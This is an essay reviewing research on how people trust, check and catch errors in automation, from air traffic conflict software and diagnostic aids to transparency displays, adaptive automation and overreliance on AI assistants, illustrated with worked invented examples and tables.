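Higher trust can come from knowing the software better or from doubting it less. Suppose two controllers each see 500 pairs of aircraft, including 100 in which at least one aircraft is climbing. The software misses ten conflicts, eight of them in those 100 pairs. Both controllers check half of all pairs at first, and both later raise their trust rating from 6 to 7. Controller A has learned that the software is weak with climbing aircraft and good with the rest, while Controller B has only become less wary.

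| | Climbing pairs checked | Other pairs checked | Total checks | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both controllers at first | 50 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 250 | 5.0 of 10 |
| Controller A later | 80 of 100 | 80 of 400 | 160 | 6.8 of 10 |
| Controller B later | 30 of 100 | 120 of 400 | 150 | 3.0 of 10 |

The figures assume that a controller who checks a pair always notices the conflict. Both controllers now check far less than before and report the same trust, but A catches more of the software's errors and B catches fewer. Counting only their checks with an eye tracker would make them seem to have become equally complacent.

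The researchers offer a similar explanation for why rising trust was associated with more caught errors in 2025. They suggest that participants' trust may have risen as they got better at predicting whether the software would highlight the right aircraft. This is reasonable, but the researchers did not measure whether participants could predict the software's failures. Workload or fatigue could also explain the result, as described above.

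A controller's initial level of trust may also matter, because someone who already trusts the software too much would not benefit from trusting it more. The 2022 result fits this explanation, but the 2025 experiment tested for the same pattern and did not find it.

The two kinds of trust are hard to tell apart at work. Balfe and colleagues observed railway signallers and found that those who left the automation alone for longer reported both a better understanding of it and more faith in it. These signallers may have understood the automation well enough to know when it was safe to look away, as controller A did, but their faith in it may also have led them to look away too often, as controller B did. To find out, researchers would need to know how many of the automation's errors each signaller caught.

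*Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) examined how the calibration of people's trust relates to their performance with an automated aid. For error management, a useful measure of calibration would be specific to the failures that might occur. For example, a researcher could ask the two controllers before each shift which aircraft the software is most likely to get wrong. Controller A would name the climbing ones, and controller B would have no specific answer.

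## Does changing these variables improve the handling of errors?

If controllers miss conflicts because they check the software too little, getting them to check more should help them catch more of them. An intervention tests this better than a correlation, because the experimenter decides who receives it. But interventions rarely change only one thing. For example, training that makes people check more may also teach them what a failure looks like, and either change could explain why they catch more failures afterwards.

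### Letting operators see the automation fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to supervise the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. An aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its output by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and recent trends, which each stayed visible for ten seconds.

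The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters gave feedback so that these students knew about the misses. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the 14th. The analysis covers 23 students.

| | Warning only | Warning plus missed faults in training |
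|---|---|---|
| Looks at system data per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone had little effect. Students who had received only a warning caught up by the second missed fault, probably because they had learned from the first one what they hadn't learned from the warning.

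The training helped only with the kind of failure it contained. Both groups looked up about 60% of the data they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted the wrong one, at almost the same rate in each group. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which people who were exposed to wrong diagnoses instead later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more when no alarm was on. A control centre that trains its staff on missed conflicts therefore shouldn't expect them to get better at rejecting bad turns the system suggests.

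It is less clear whether extra checking produced the improvement. Students who caught the first fault the aid missed had not checked significantly more beforehand than those who overlooked it. The sample was small enough that a real difference could have gone undetected, but the training may also have worked by teaching students which readings to watch when the aid gives no warning.

#### Does it make people reject wrong advice?

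Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a version of the same simulation with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

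Among students who worked with the aid for the full two hours, an early failure caused a sharp drop in trust. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and it still stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. The students who had seen the early failure did not check less as their trust recovered. They looked up 97% of the data they needed, compared with 92% for the others. In Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, drivers seemed to resume their normal monitoring before their trust had recovered. The drivers had videos to return to, whereas each new alarm gave the students a reason to check.

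A gap of five percentage points in checking seems too small to explain why one group accepted the wrong diagnosis more than four times as often. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not checked all of the relevant data. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low. An early failure may therefore make people read the numbers more carefully as well as look at more of them.

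Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students still accepted the wrong diagnosis. But a fall from 20% to 5% would be valuable in a control room.

It is unclear how long the benefit lasts, because these tests ran for two hours at most. An aid that misses one training fault in five also fails far more often than mature conflict software would, so a controller who works for a year after training without seeing a failure may gradually stop checking.

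### Showing the automation's reasoning

Researchers call automation transparent when its display shows the operator what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A controller who can see why the software recommends a turn can use that reason to check the recommendation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent versions of the same automation.

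The results were most encouraging when people had to accept or reject the automation's proposals. In one experiment, transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections, and in a similar experiment it increased correct responses overall. The correct rejections matter most here because each one is an automation error that a person caught. Nine experiments measured situation awareness and found a mix of improvements and null results. Workload rose in only two of the 17 experiments.

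Where the information appears also seems to matter. In an experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed nuclear operators detected more deviations in the plant when displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned. In another of their experiments, separate displays showed what a program running the whole plant was doing, and operators detected fewer deviations and verified less. One explanation is that a separate display draws attention away from the plant. Conflict software could avoid this by drawing each aircraft's predicted path on the traffic display instead of listing its calculations on a second screen.

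In six of the 17 experiments, people only watched the automation and never had to intervene, so those results provide little evidence about correcting errors. Twelve used non-expert participants. A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites, was more favourable, finding that transparency greatly improved accuracy. It covered both automation failures and normal operation.

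#### A confidence figure that did not help

The second experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* gives reason for caution. Fifty-six students steered a ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that gave wrong advice on eight of the 32 problems that required a turn. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation.

| | With confidence figure | Without |
|---|---|---|
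| Followed correct advice | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Average trust (1–10) | 7.2 | 8.1 |

None of these differences was significant. We estimate from the standard errors that the true effect of the display on following wrong advice lies between a reduction of 8 percentage points and an increase of 26. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the display did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

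The confidence figures may be part of the problem. On the 12 hardest problems, the aid was wrong five times but displayed a confidence of 65–69%. On the nine easiest, it was never wrong and displayed 75–80%. Its accuracy therefore ranged from 58% to 100%, while its displayed confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%. Even a student who believed a figure of 67% had good reason to follow the advice, unless they could do better alone.

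The first experiment used a simpler kind of transparency. Before they began, 72 students learned that the aid took the rules of the road for ships into account. They followed 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85% in an earlier study whose aid ignored those rules, and they followed its correct advice more often. Both differences are desirable, but the comparison is between separate experiments, and the aid's method changed along with the explanation. Each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

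#### More trust, fewer errors caught

Designers often hope that explanations will increase trust. Suppose the conflict software makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and a redesign raises controllers' trust so that they accept 80% of all recommendations instead of 70%. If they accept good and bad advice equally often, the result is:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 63 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
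| Bad recommendations rejected | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 66 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

After the redesign, the controllers catch a third fewer of the software's errors, but they make more correct decisions overall because they accept more of its advice, good and bad, and most of it is good. A centre that measured only correct decisions would therefore consider the redesign a success.

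An intervention improves error handling only if it widens the gap between how often people accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice. In the ship experiment, that gap was about 16 percentage points when students saw the confidence figure and 23 when they didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the figure helped students tell good advice from bad.

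### Helping with one thing and hurting another

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer drawback. Twenty-four US Army aviators each completed four sessions of simulated cockpit tasks with automation that could take over some of the work. The display showed the automation's state and its reasons for acting in two sessions and hid them in the other two.

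The transparent displays raised workload, and the aviators became less efficient at handling several tasks and worse at monitoring the system. They also understood the situation less well and were worse at anticipating what would happen next. Trust did not rise significantly (*p* = .098).

People may have understood less when they had more information because an aviator has to follow the automation and the flight at the same time, and attention to one takes attention away from the other. If the conflict software gives ten recommendations in five minutes and each explanation takes six seconds to read, the controller spends one of those five minutes reading. They may then understand better what the software is doing but be less aware of where the aircraft are.

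This may also be why the drawback was greater than in most of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. When someone's main job is to judge a proposal, considering the reasons for it is part of that job, but the aviators also had to attend to several other tasks.

Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's reasoning by default and showing it on demand or in selected phases of flight. But they base this on measures of workload, situation awareness and trust, not on how many automation errors people caught. A display that takes effort to read might still reveal errors that people would otherwise miss. Before recommending against such a display on safety grounds, we would need to know how often that happens and how many other errors people miss while reading it.

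### Making checks cheaper

Information on demand works as an optional checking tool, because the operator decides when a check is worth the effort. A good tool makes each check take less attention. In the invented example of software that occasionally freezes, each check took 1 point of the controller's attention, and the best interval between checks was about 15.5 minutes. If a tool reduced that to a quarter of a point, the best interval would be just under eight minutes. The controller would then catch about two thirds of five-minute faults instead of one third, and would spend half as much attention on checking overall.

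This calculation assumes that anyone who checks the data will notice the fault. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, four of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary data but failed to take it in. A tool that only showed the numbers faster wouldn't have helped them much. It would probably be better to show the relevant comparison, such as the actual gas flow beside the flow the diagnosis implies.

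Optional tools are also better suited to checking wrong advice than to finding conflicts the software missed. When the software recommends a turn, the controller knows which two aircraft to check. When it misses a conflict, a tool that calculates the future separation of any chosen pair helps only if the controller already suspects that pair. With 20 aircraft in the sector, there are 190 possible pairs.

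The tool could check every pair automatically, but it would then be a second conflict detector, and controllers might depend on it as they do on the first. Two detectors that each miss 5% of conflicts would together miss only one in 400 if their errors were independent. But if both receive the same wrong height for an aircraft, they can miss the same conflict.

### Automation that adjusts to the operator

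Adaptive automation adjusts the machine's share of the work to suit the operator's current state or performance. Vogl and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the system monitors signals such as heart rate, pupil size, eye movements and task demands. A model uses these signals to estimate the operator's workload or fatigue, and the automation takes on or gives back tasks when the estimate approaches a set limit.

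One of several kinds of trigger is a drop in performance. A system that uses it is reactive, because something has to get worse before it acts. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes a simulator that tracks performance on each subtask and, when it falls below a threshold, flashes a light to suggest switching on the automation. In the control centre, a missed conflict would come too late to serve as a trigger, so the system would have to monitor something more routine, such as slow handovers of aircraft to the next sector.

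Physiological triggers could act earlier, but *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cautions that they are not necessarily valid indicators of what someone is thinking or feeling. A controller's pulse might quicken because of overload or because they have just climbed the stairs. The third option is to ask people to rate their own state, as the researchers did in that experiment.

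#### A predictor that holds up

A trigger needs a predictor that works the same way across groups of operators, and trust ratings don't yet do so. Based on the 2022 air traffic control experiment, a designer would make the system respond when trust rises, but based on its 2025 successor, when trust falls. Workload is more promising, although it predicted missed conflicts only in the 2025 experiment.

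#### Enough warning

In the 2025 air traffic control experiment, ratings were three minutes apart, and the last rating used to predict each failure came between 2 minutes 10 seconds and 3 minutes 47 seconds before it. This gives useful warning when a high rating has already been recorded, but the system could be too slow to catch a sudden change.

Suppose a controller's workload jumps just after a rating. The next rating is nearly three minutes away, and averaging it with the previous one, as the researchers did, shows only half the rise. The average may not cross the threshold until the rating after that, almost six minutes after the jump. Two aircraft that were 80 miles apart and flying head-on when the workload jumped would have come too close more than a minute before then. Asking for ratings more often would shorten the delay but interrupt the controller more. The experimenters could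 pause their simulation while people answered, which a control centre can't do with real aircraft.

#### Few enough needless switches

A state-based trigger faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as the conflict software. Suppose a controller is overloaded in 10% of three-minute periods. Let *p* be that share, *H* the share of overloaded periods in which the trigger acts, and *F* the share of other periods in which it acts needlessly. Acting in an overloaded period raises the controller's chance of catching a missed conflict by *G*, and acting needlessly lowers it by *L*, perhaps because the change disrupts their picture of the traffic. If the software is equally likely to miss a conflict in any period, the trigger helps overall only if:

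*pHG* > (1 − *p*)*FL*

The table compares two settings of one trigger, with *G* at 20 percentage points and *L* at 10. Both settings distinguish overload equally well, with a *d′* of about 1.7. All the numbers are invented.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Acts in overloaded periods (*H*) | 80% | 52% |
| Acts in other periods (*F*) | 20% | 5% |
| Average time between needless switches | 17 minutes | 67 minutes |
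| Extra catches per 1,000 software misses | 16 | 10.4 |
| Lost catches per 1,000 software misses | 18 | 4.5 |
| Net effect | 2 fewer | about 6 more |

The sensitive setting responds to most periods of overload but makes error management slightly worse, because normal periods are nine times as common. The strict setting misses nearly half of the overloaded periods but improves error management slightly. This benefit would disappear if each needless switch worsened error management by more than about 23 percentage points.

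Needless switches should do less damage if the operator has to agree to them first. Vogl and colleagues compared voluntary handoffs, which the aviator had to accept, with forced ones. Voluntary handoffs helped aviators maintain their understanding of the situation during the switch. They also improved measures of trust, which included a questionnaire and how people used and monitored the automation. Ranes and colleagues had already found that aviators accepted more prompts when their workload was higher, which suggests that people tend to accept help when they need it more. However, a severely overloaded controller may not notice the prompt.

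Vogl and colleagues found that voluntary handoffs reduced "over-monitoring" of automated tasks, which they count as a benefit. Another researcher might call the same reduction complacency. The better description depends on how often the automation fails and what else the aviators did with the time. All four sessions used adaptive automation, so the study can't show whether it works better than automation that stays the same.

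#### Which way to switch?

Even with a perfect estimate of workload, it would be unclear how the system should respond. Giving the software more of the work should relieve an overloaded controller, but it may also make the controller slower to resolve conflicts that the software misses, as the 2025 experiment found. Giving the software less of the work might keep the controller more engaged with the traffic, but it adds work when the controller is already overloaded.

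If the controller is about to lose track of the traffic, the software should probably take over more work, because it will handle most conflicts correctly. But giving it more work could be a mistake if the controller is coping and the software often fails in the current conditions, such as a storm that makes pilots leave their planned routes. A trigger that measures only the operator can't distinguish these two cases.

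An adaptive system can also change the task instead of the automation, for instance by rescheduling work or presenting information differently. Sending the next few arrivals through a neighbouring sector would reduce the controller's workload without making them more dependent on the software, if the neighbouring controller can take the extra aircraft.

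## Does the same account hold for people who work with AI assistants?

Suppose the control centre's manager gives an AI assistant 200 incident reports and asks how often controllers overrode the conflict software, and why. The assistant returns a fluent two-page summary within a minute. It has put some reports in the wrong category, and nothing in the summary shows which ones.

The manager now has much the same problem as the controller, because the machine has made an error with no warning. Recent experiments suggest that how people handle such errors depends on the user, the AI and the task together, as it does with alarms and autopilots. There is less evidence that ratings of trust or workload predict who will catch an error.

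### What changes when the automation writes its answers

Much of the evidence on dependence comes from aids that gave a yes-or-no or multiple-choice recommendation. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) question how far this evidence applies to systems that take open-ended requests and produce whole documents. A summary can be right in nine paragraphs and wrong in the tenth, so the user can't accept or reject it as a whole.

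The wording of the request also affects the result. If the manager doesn't say whether ignoring a recommendation counts as overriding it, the assistant may use a definition the manager didn't intend. Anthis and colleagues note that users are often unsure whether they or the tool caused an error, and with an AI assistant both may have contributed.

Errors can also be hard to notice because they are well written. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models can present invented facts in the same confident prose as true ones. They cite lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that did not exist. Assistants also often explain their advice, and *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* warns that a fluent explanation can make weak reasoning more credible.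 A well-written summary can therefore mislead the manager into thinking it is correct, whereas the conflict software simply gives the controller no alert when it misses a conflict.

Engineers can estimate how often conflict software is right because it does one job. An assistant does thousands of jobs, and it may fail at something people find easy after succeeding at something they find hard. Its developer may also replace the underlying model. The manager therefore can't calibrate trust to a single figure and needs to know which kinds of request tend to go wrong. Few users have been trained in this, whereas controllers train on their equipment before they supervise it.

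Checking may take as long as doing the work. If each report takes three minutes to read, checking all 200 takes ten hours, as long as the manager would have needed without the assistant. Reading a random 20 takes one hour. If the assistant misclassified 20 of the 200 reports, the sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If it misclassified only one, the chance is 10%.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify an answer by considering how serious an error would be. Checking selectively is sensible for the same reason that a controller shouldn't check the software every minute, but it works only if people can judge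 how serious an error would be before they know what the error is.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

AI researchers usually say "reliance" where human factors researchers would say "dependence". Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as the behaviour of adopting a wrong output or delegating something one shouldn't. Acting on wrong advice corresponds to complying with a false alarm. People can also rely on an assistant's silence, for example when it reviews a contract and flags nothing, but researchers usually measure reliance on the advice it gives.

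*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people depended on AI when they should. The goal is for people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and follow only the correct advice. In 20 of the studies, participants answered a question alone, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The table shows invented results for one user who answers 100 yes-or-no questions in this way.

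| First answer | AI's advice | Number of questions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The older measures don't take the first answer into account. The AI was wrong on 20 questions and the user gave a wrong final answer on 16 of them, so the overreliance rate is 80%. The AI was right on the other 80 and the user gave a wrong final answer on 6 of those, so the underreliance rate is 7.5%.

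In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two newer measures that also use the user's first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often the user corrects a wrong first answer after seeing correct advice, here 24 times out of 30, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is how often the user keeps a correct first answer despite wrong advice, here 4 times out of 10, or 40%.

The newer measures separate resistance to bad advice from skill at the task. In ten of the 16 cases that count as overreliance, the user was wrong before seeing the advice, and the advice changed nothing. A more skilled user might start with the right answer on all 20 questions and keep it 40% of the time. That user's overreliance rate would be 60%, even though both users resisted wrong advice equally well.

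The advice still raised the first user's accuracy from 60% to 78%, though the AI alone would have scored 80%.

Asking people for a first answer, as these measures require, may make them think harder than they normally would. In ordinary use, the manager would probably consult the assistant before forming a view. The measures also need a correct answer to score against, which a summary or a piece of career advice may not have. Raees and Papangelis add that 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven used simulated AI.

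### Experiments on the user, the AI and the task

#### Learning from an assistant's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust to an assistant's accuracy. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had the model argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

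For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question the student had been unsure about, and the model always argued against the student's answer. About half the students had answered correctly.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who switched to its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Students therefore took the record into account, but most still followed a model that had just been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. When a model that had always been right argued for a wrong answer, 23 of 24 students accepted that answer. Across all three groups, students were no more likely to resist false arguments than true ones.

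In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations without learning the correct answers, and the model's record made no significant difference. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that when people received feedback, a helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, possibly because people in the later experiments had been confident about the final question.

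The AI's accuracy affected how much people depended on it only when the task revealed its errors, which is an interaction between the automation and the task. A controller who misses a conflict will probably learn about it when the aircraft come too close, whereas a manager who reads an AI's summary may never learn that it was wrong.

#### Does expertise protect people?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether tutors' praise of students was effective. Participants saw GPT-4's verdicts, which were right 80% of the time, either alone or with highlighted text, written reasoning or both. The table shows how often participants answered wrongly when GPT-4 was wrong.

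| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 79% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasoning | 72% | 84% |

The first row shows the weakness of the older measure. People got more than half of these items wrong without any advice, so we can't attribute all the errors in the other rows to the AI. Still, its wrong verdicts made both groups less accurate, and written reasoning lowered their accuracy further.

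The tutors' advantage ranged from 5 to 14 percentage points depending on the display. This looks like an interaction between user and automation, but it could be chance, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts per display. Expertise is a doubtful explanation for the advantage, because without AI the tutors were right 70% of the time and the lay people 71%. The tutors were also younger, at 22 on average compared with 39.

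The tutors may have resisted all advice, whether right or wrong. They also rejected more correct verdicts than the lay people did, and their overall accuracy was lower (71% compared with 75%). *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a reanalysis of data from an art task. People whose performance held up better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

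Radiology provides better evidence that expertise matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The very experienced readers' advantage was about 3 percentage points with good advice and 26 with bad advice, much as the benefit of expertise varied with workload in the invented control centre.

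#### Varying the task

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial managers either a chatbot or a dashboard for three decisions of increasing complexity. The chatbot reduced workload overall, but its advantage shrank as the decisions became more complex. The managers' skill with data did not reliably change the effect. Everyone made the decisions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the shrinking advantage.

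Anthis and colleagues showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference to the bids.

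Bids fell by 6 cents, while the expected reward, calculated from the tool's record alone, fell by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Participants had to write their own prompts, so the chance of success they expected also depended on how well they thought they could do that. The smaller drop in bids is therefore not necessarily an underreaction.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings that support treating joint performance as emergent. In one study, an AI's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of a person working with it. In another, people's ability with AI was distinct from their ability without it. An employer who tests the assistant and the employee separately may therefore not know how well they will work together.

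### Does trust predict who accepts a wrong answer?

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) collected trust ratings for every decision. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged AI recommendations for 21 fictional cases, and 11 of the recommendations were wrong. The clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. They trusted the wrong ones about 0.8 points less on a scale from 1 to 7. They thus had some sense that something was wrong, but often not enough to reject the advice.

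These ratings aren't a fair test of whether trust predicts acceptance, because the clinicians gave them after choosing whether to accept the recommendation. One of the three questions in the trust score was even about how likely they were to act on it. But each rating came before the next case. The researchers found that trust in one recommendation was associated with trust in the next, and the same data could be used to test whether it also predicts the next decision.

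Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, come closer to linking trust with missed errors. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems with the option of consulting a chatbot, and hidden prompts made its answers right or wrong. Participants' accuracy was about 46% without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Combining payment for correct answers with feedback on each problem did not eliminate the harm from wrong advice.

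In the 2025 air traffic control experiment, students with higher average trust did not catch significantly fewer errors. One possible reason this differs from Shaw and Nave's result is that their participants could choose whether to open the chatbot. Trust could affect both that choice and what they did with the answer, whereas the conflict software ran whether or not the students trusted it. The types of error also differed, since the chatbot erred by giving wrong advice and the conflict software erred by giving none.

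Shaw and Nave compared people by their general trust in AI, so their result doesn't show that a person becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as their trust in an assistant rises. Researchers could test that with repeated trust ratings, as in the air traffic control experiments.

Better calibration may not be enough either. In one dataset that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning helped people assess their own performance more accurately, but their performance when the AI was wrong stayed about the same.

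### A simulated population of AI users

Most experiments study people one at a time, but the manager in the example has colleagues who also use the assistant. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 users over 100 rounds of tasks. In each round, a simulated user solves the task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks it. The user's trust in the AI and the cost of each option determine which choice is most likely.

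The outcome then changes the agent's trust. Checking an answer shows whether the AI was right. Accepting it unchecked gives a weaker signal that tends to make the AI look more reliable than it is. Agents who stop checking therefore learn less about the AI's mistakes, as do operators who trust automation too much.

Biswas scores overreliance as 1 when an agent accepts a wrong answer unchecked, .5 when the accepted answer is partly right, and 0 otherwise. The average rose from about .02 to .38 as tasks became harder. On hard tasks, it was .38 with a poor AI and .16 with a good one. Some overreliance, measured this way, is unavoidable. If an AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, an agent who always accepts its answers will score .15, even if accepting them is the best choice.

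In another version, agents could see how many of their neighbours had used the AI unchecked, which made doing the same more attractive. Average overreliance rose from about .30 to .51, and checking almost disappeared. When some agents checked less, their neighbours did too, which led the first agents to check even less. When agents were connected so that they could learn from one another's results, but without this pressure to conform, overreliance stayed at about .30.

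The simulation shows what such a loop can do if it exists, but not how people behave. Biswas assumed that agents copy unchecked use, and chose the strength of this copying rather than estimating it from human data. At a strength of .3, when all of an agent's neighbours accept answers unchecked, its odds of accepting an answer instead of checking it are about 20 times what they would be without that pressure.

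Its results on remedies also need careful interpretation. Making checking visible to neighbours eliminated overreliance, whereas making checks easier helped only a little. But Biswas gave visible checking a strength of 1.0, which multiplies the odds of checking by about 22,000 if all of an agent's neighbours check, so it isn't surprising that the remedy worked. When Biswas set the strength lower, agents recovered only partly.

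### Are other people a fourth source?

McBride, Rogers and Fisk's classification has no separate class for colleagues or employers. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, instead sort the causes of excessive dependence into the user, the technical design and the organisation, with the task as an additional layer. They argue that the US Army's training and procedures for its Patriot missile system favoured the machine, while the Navy's for its AEGIS system favoured the human. Because the two systems are different, the comparison can't isolate the organisation's effect.

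In the UK Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The organisation depended on the software's figures, and the people who used the software day to day were harmed by its errors. A theory based only on an operator's trust would not account for this.

One objection to adding a fourth source is that an employer can affect the manager through the other three. Training changes the user, purchasing decisions change the AI, and deadlines change the task. If the control centre allows one hour for a summary that takes ten hours to check, we can describe the deadline as a feature of the task without mentioning the organisation.

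This works less well for the influence of colleagues. Two managers could have the same training, assistant, reports and deadline, but one might work among people who check the assistant's output and the other among people who never do. If the second manager checks less as a result, the difference does not come from any of the original three sources. Lee and See's account includes some evidence of such influence, since gossip about a warning system's false alarms changed how quickly people responded to it.

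It therefore seems reasonable to add other people as a fourth source, and to count an employer's rules under whichever source they change. The influence of other people would also interact with the other sources. For example, a colleague's example probably matters most when the manager gets no feedback on the assistant's errors, because the manager then has little else to judge it by.

Colleagues can also catch errors but, like a second conflict detector, they help little if they repeat the same mistakes. Ibrahim et al. warn that failures can spread when many organisations use the same AI system. If the manager asks a colleague to verify the summary and the colleague gives the reports to the same assistant, it may misclassify the same reports again, leaving the manager more confident in the wrong figures.
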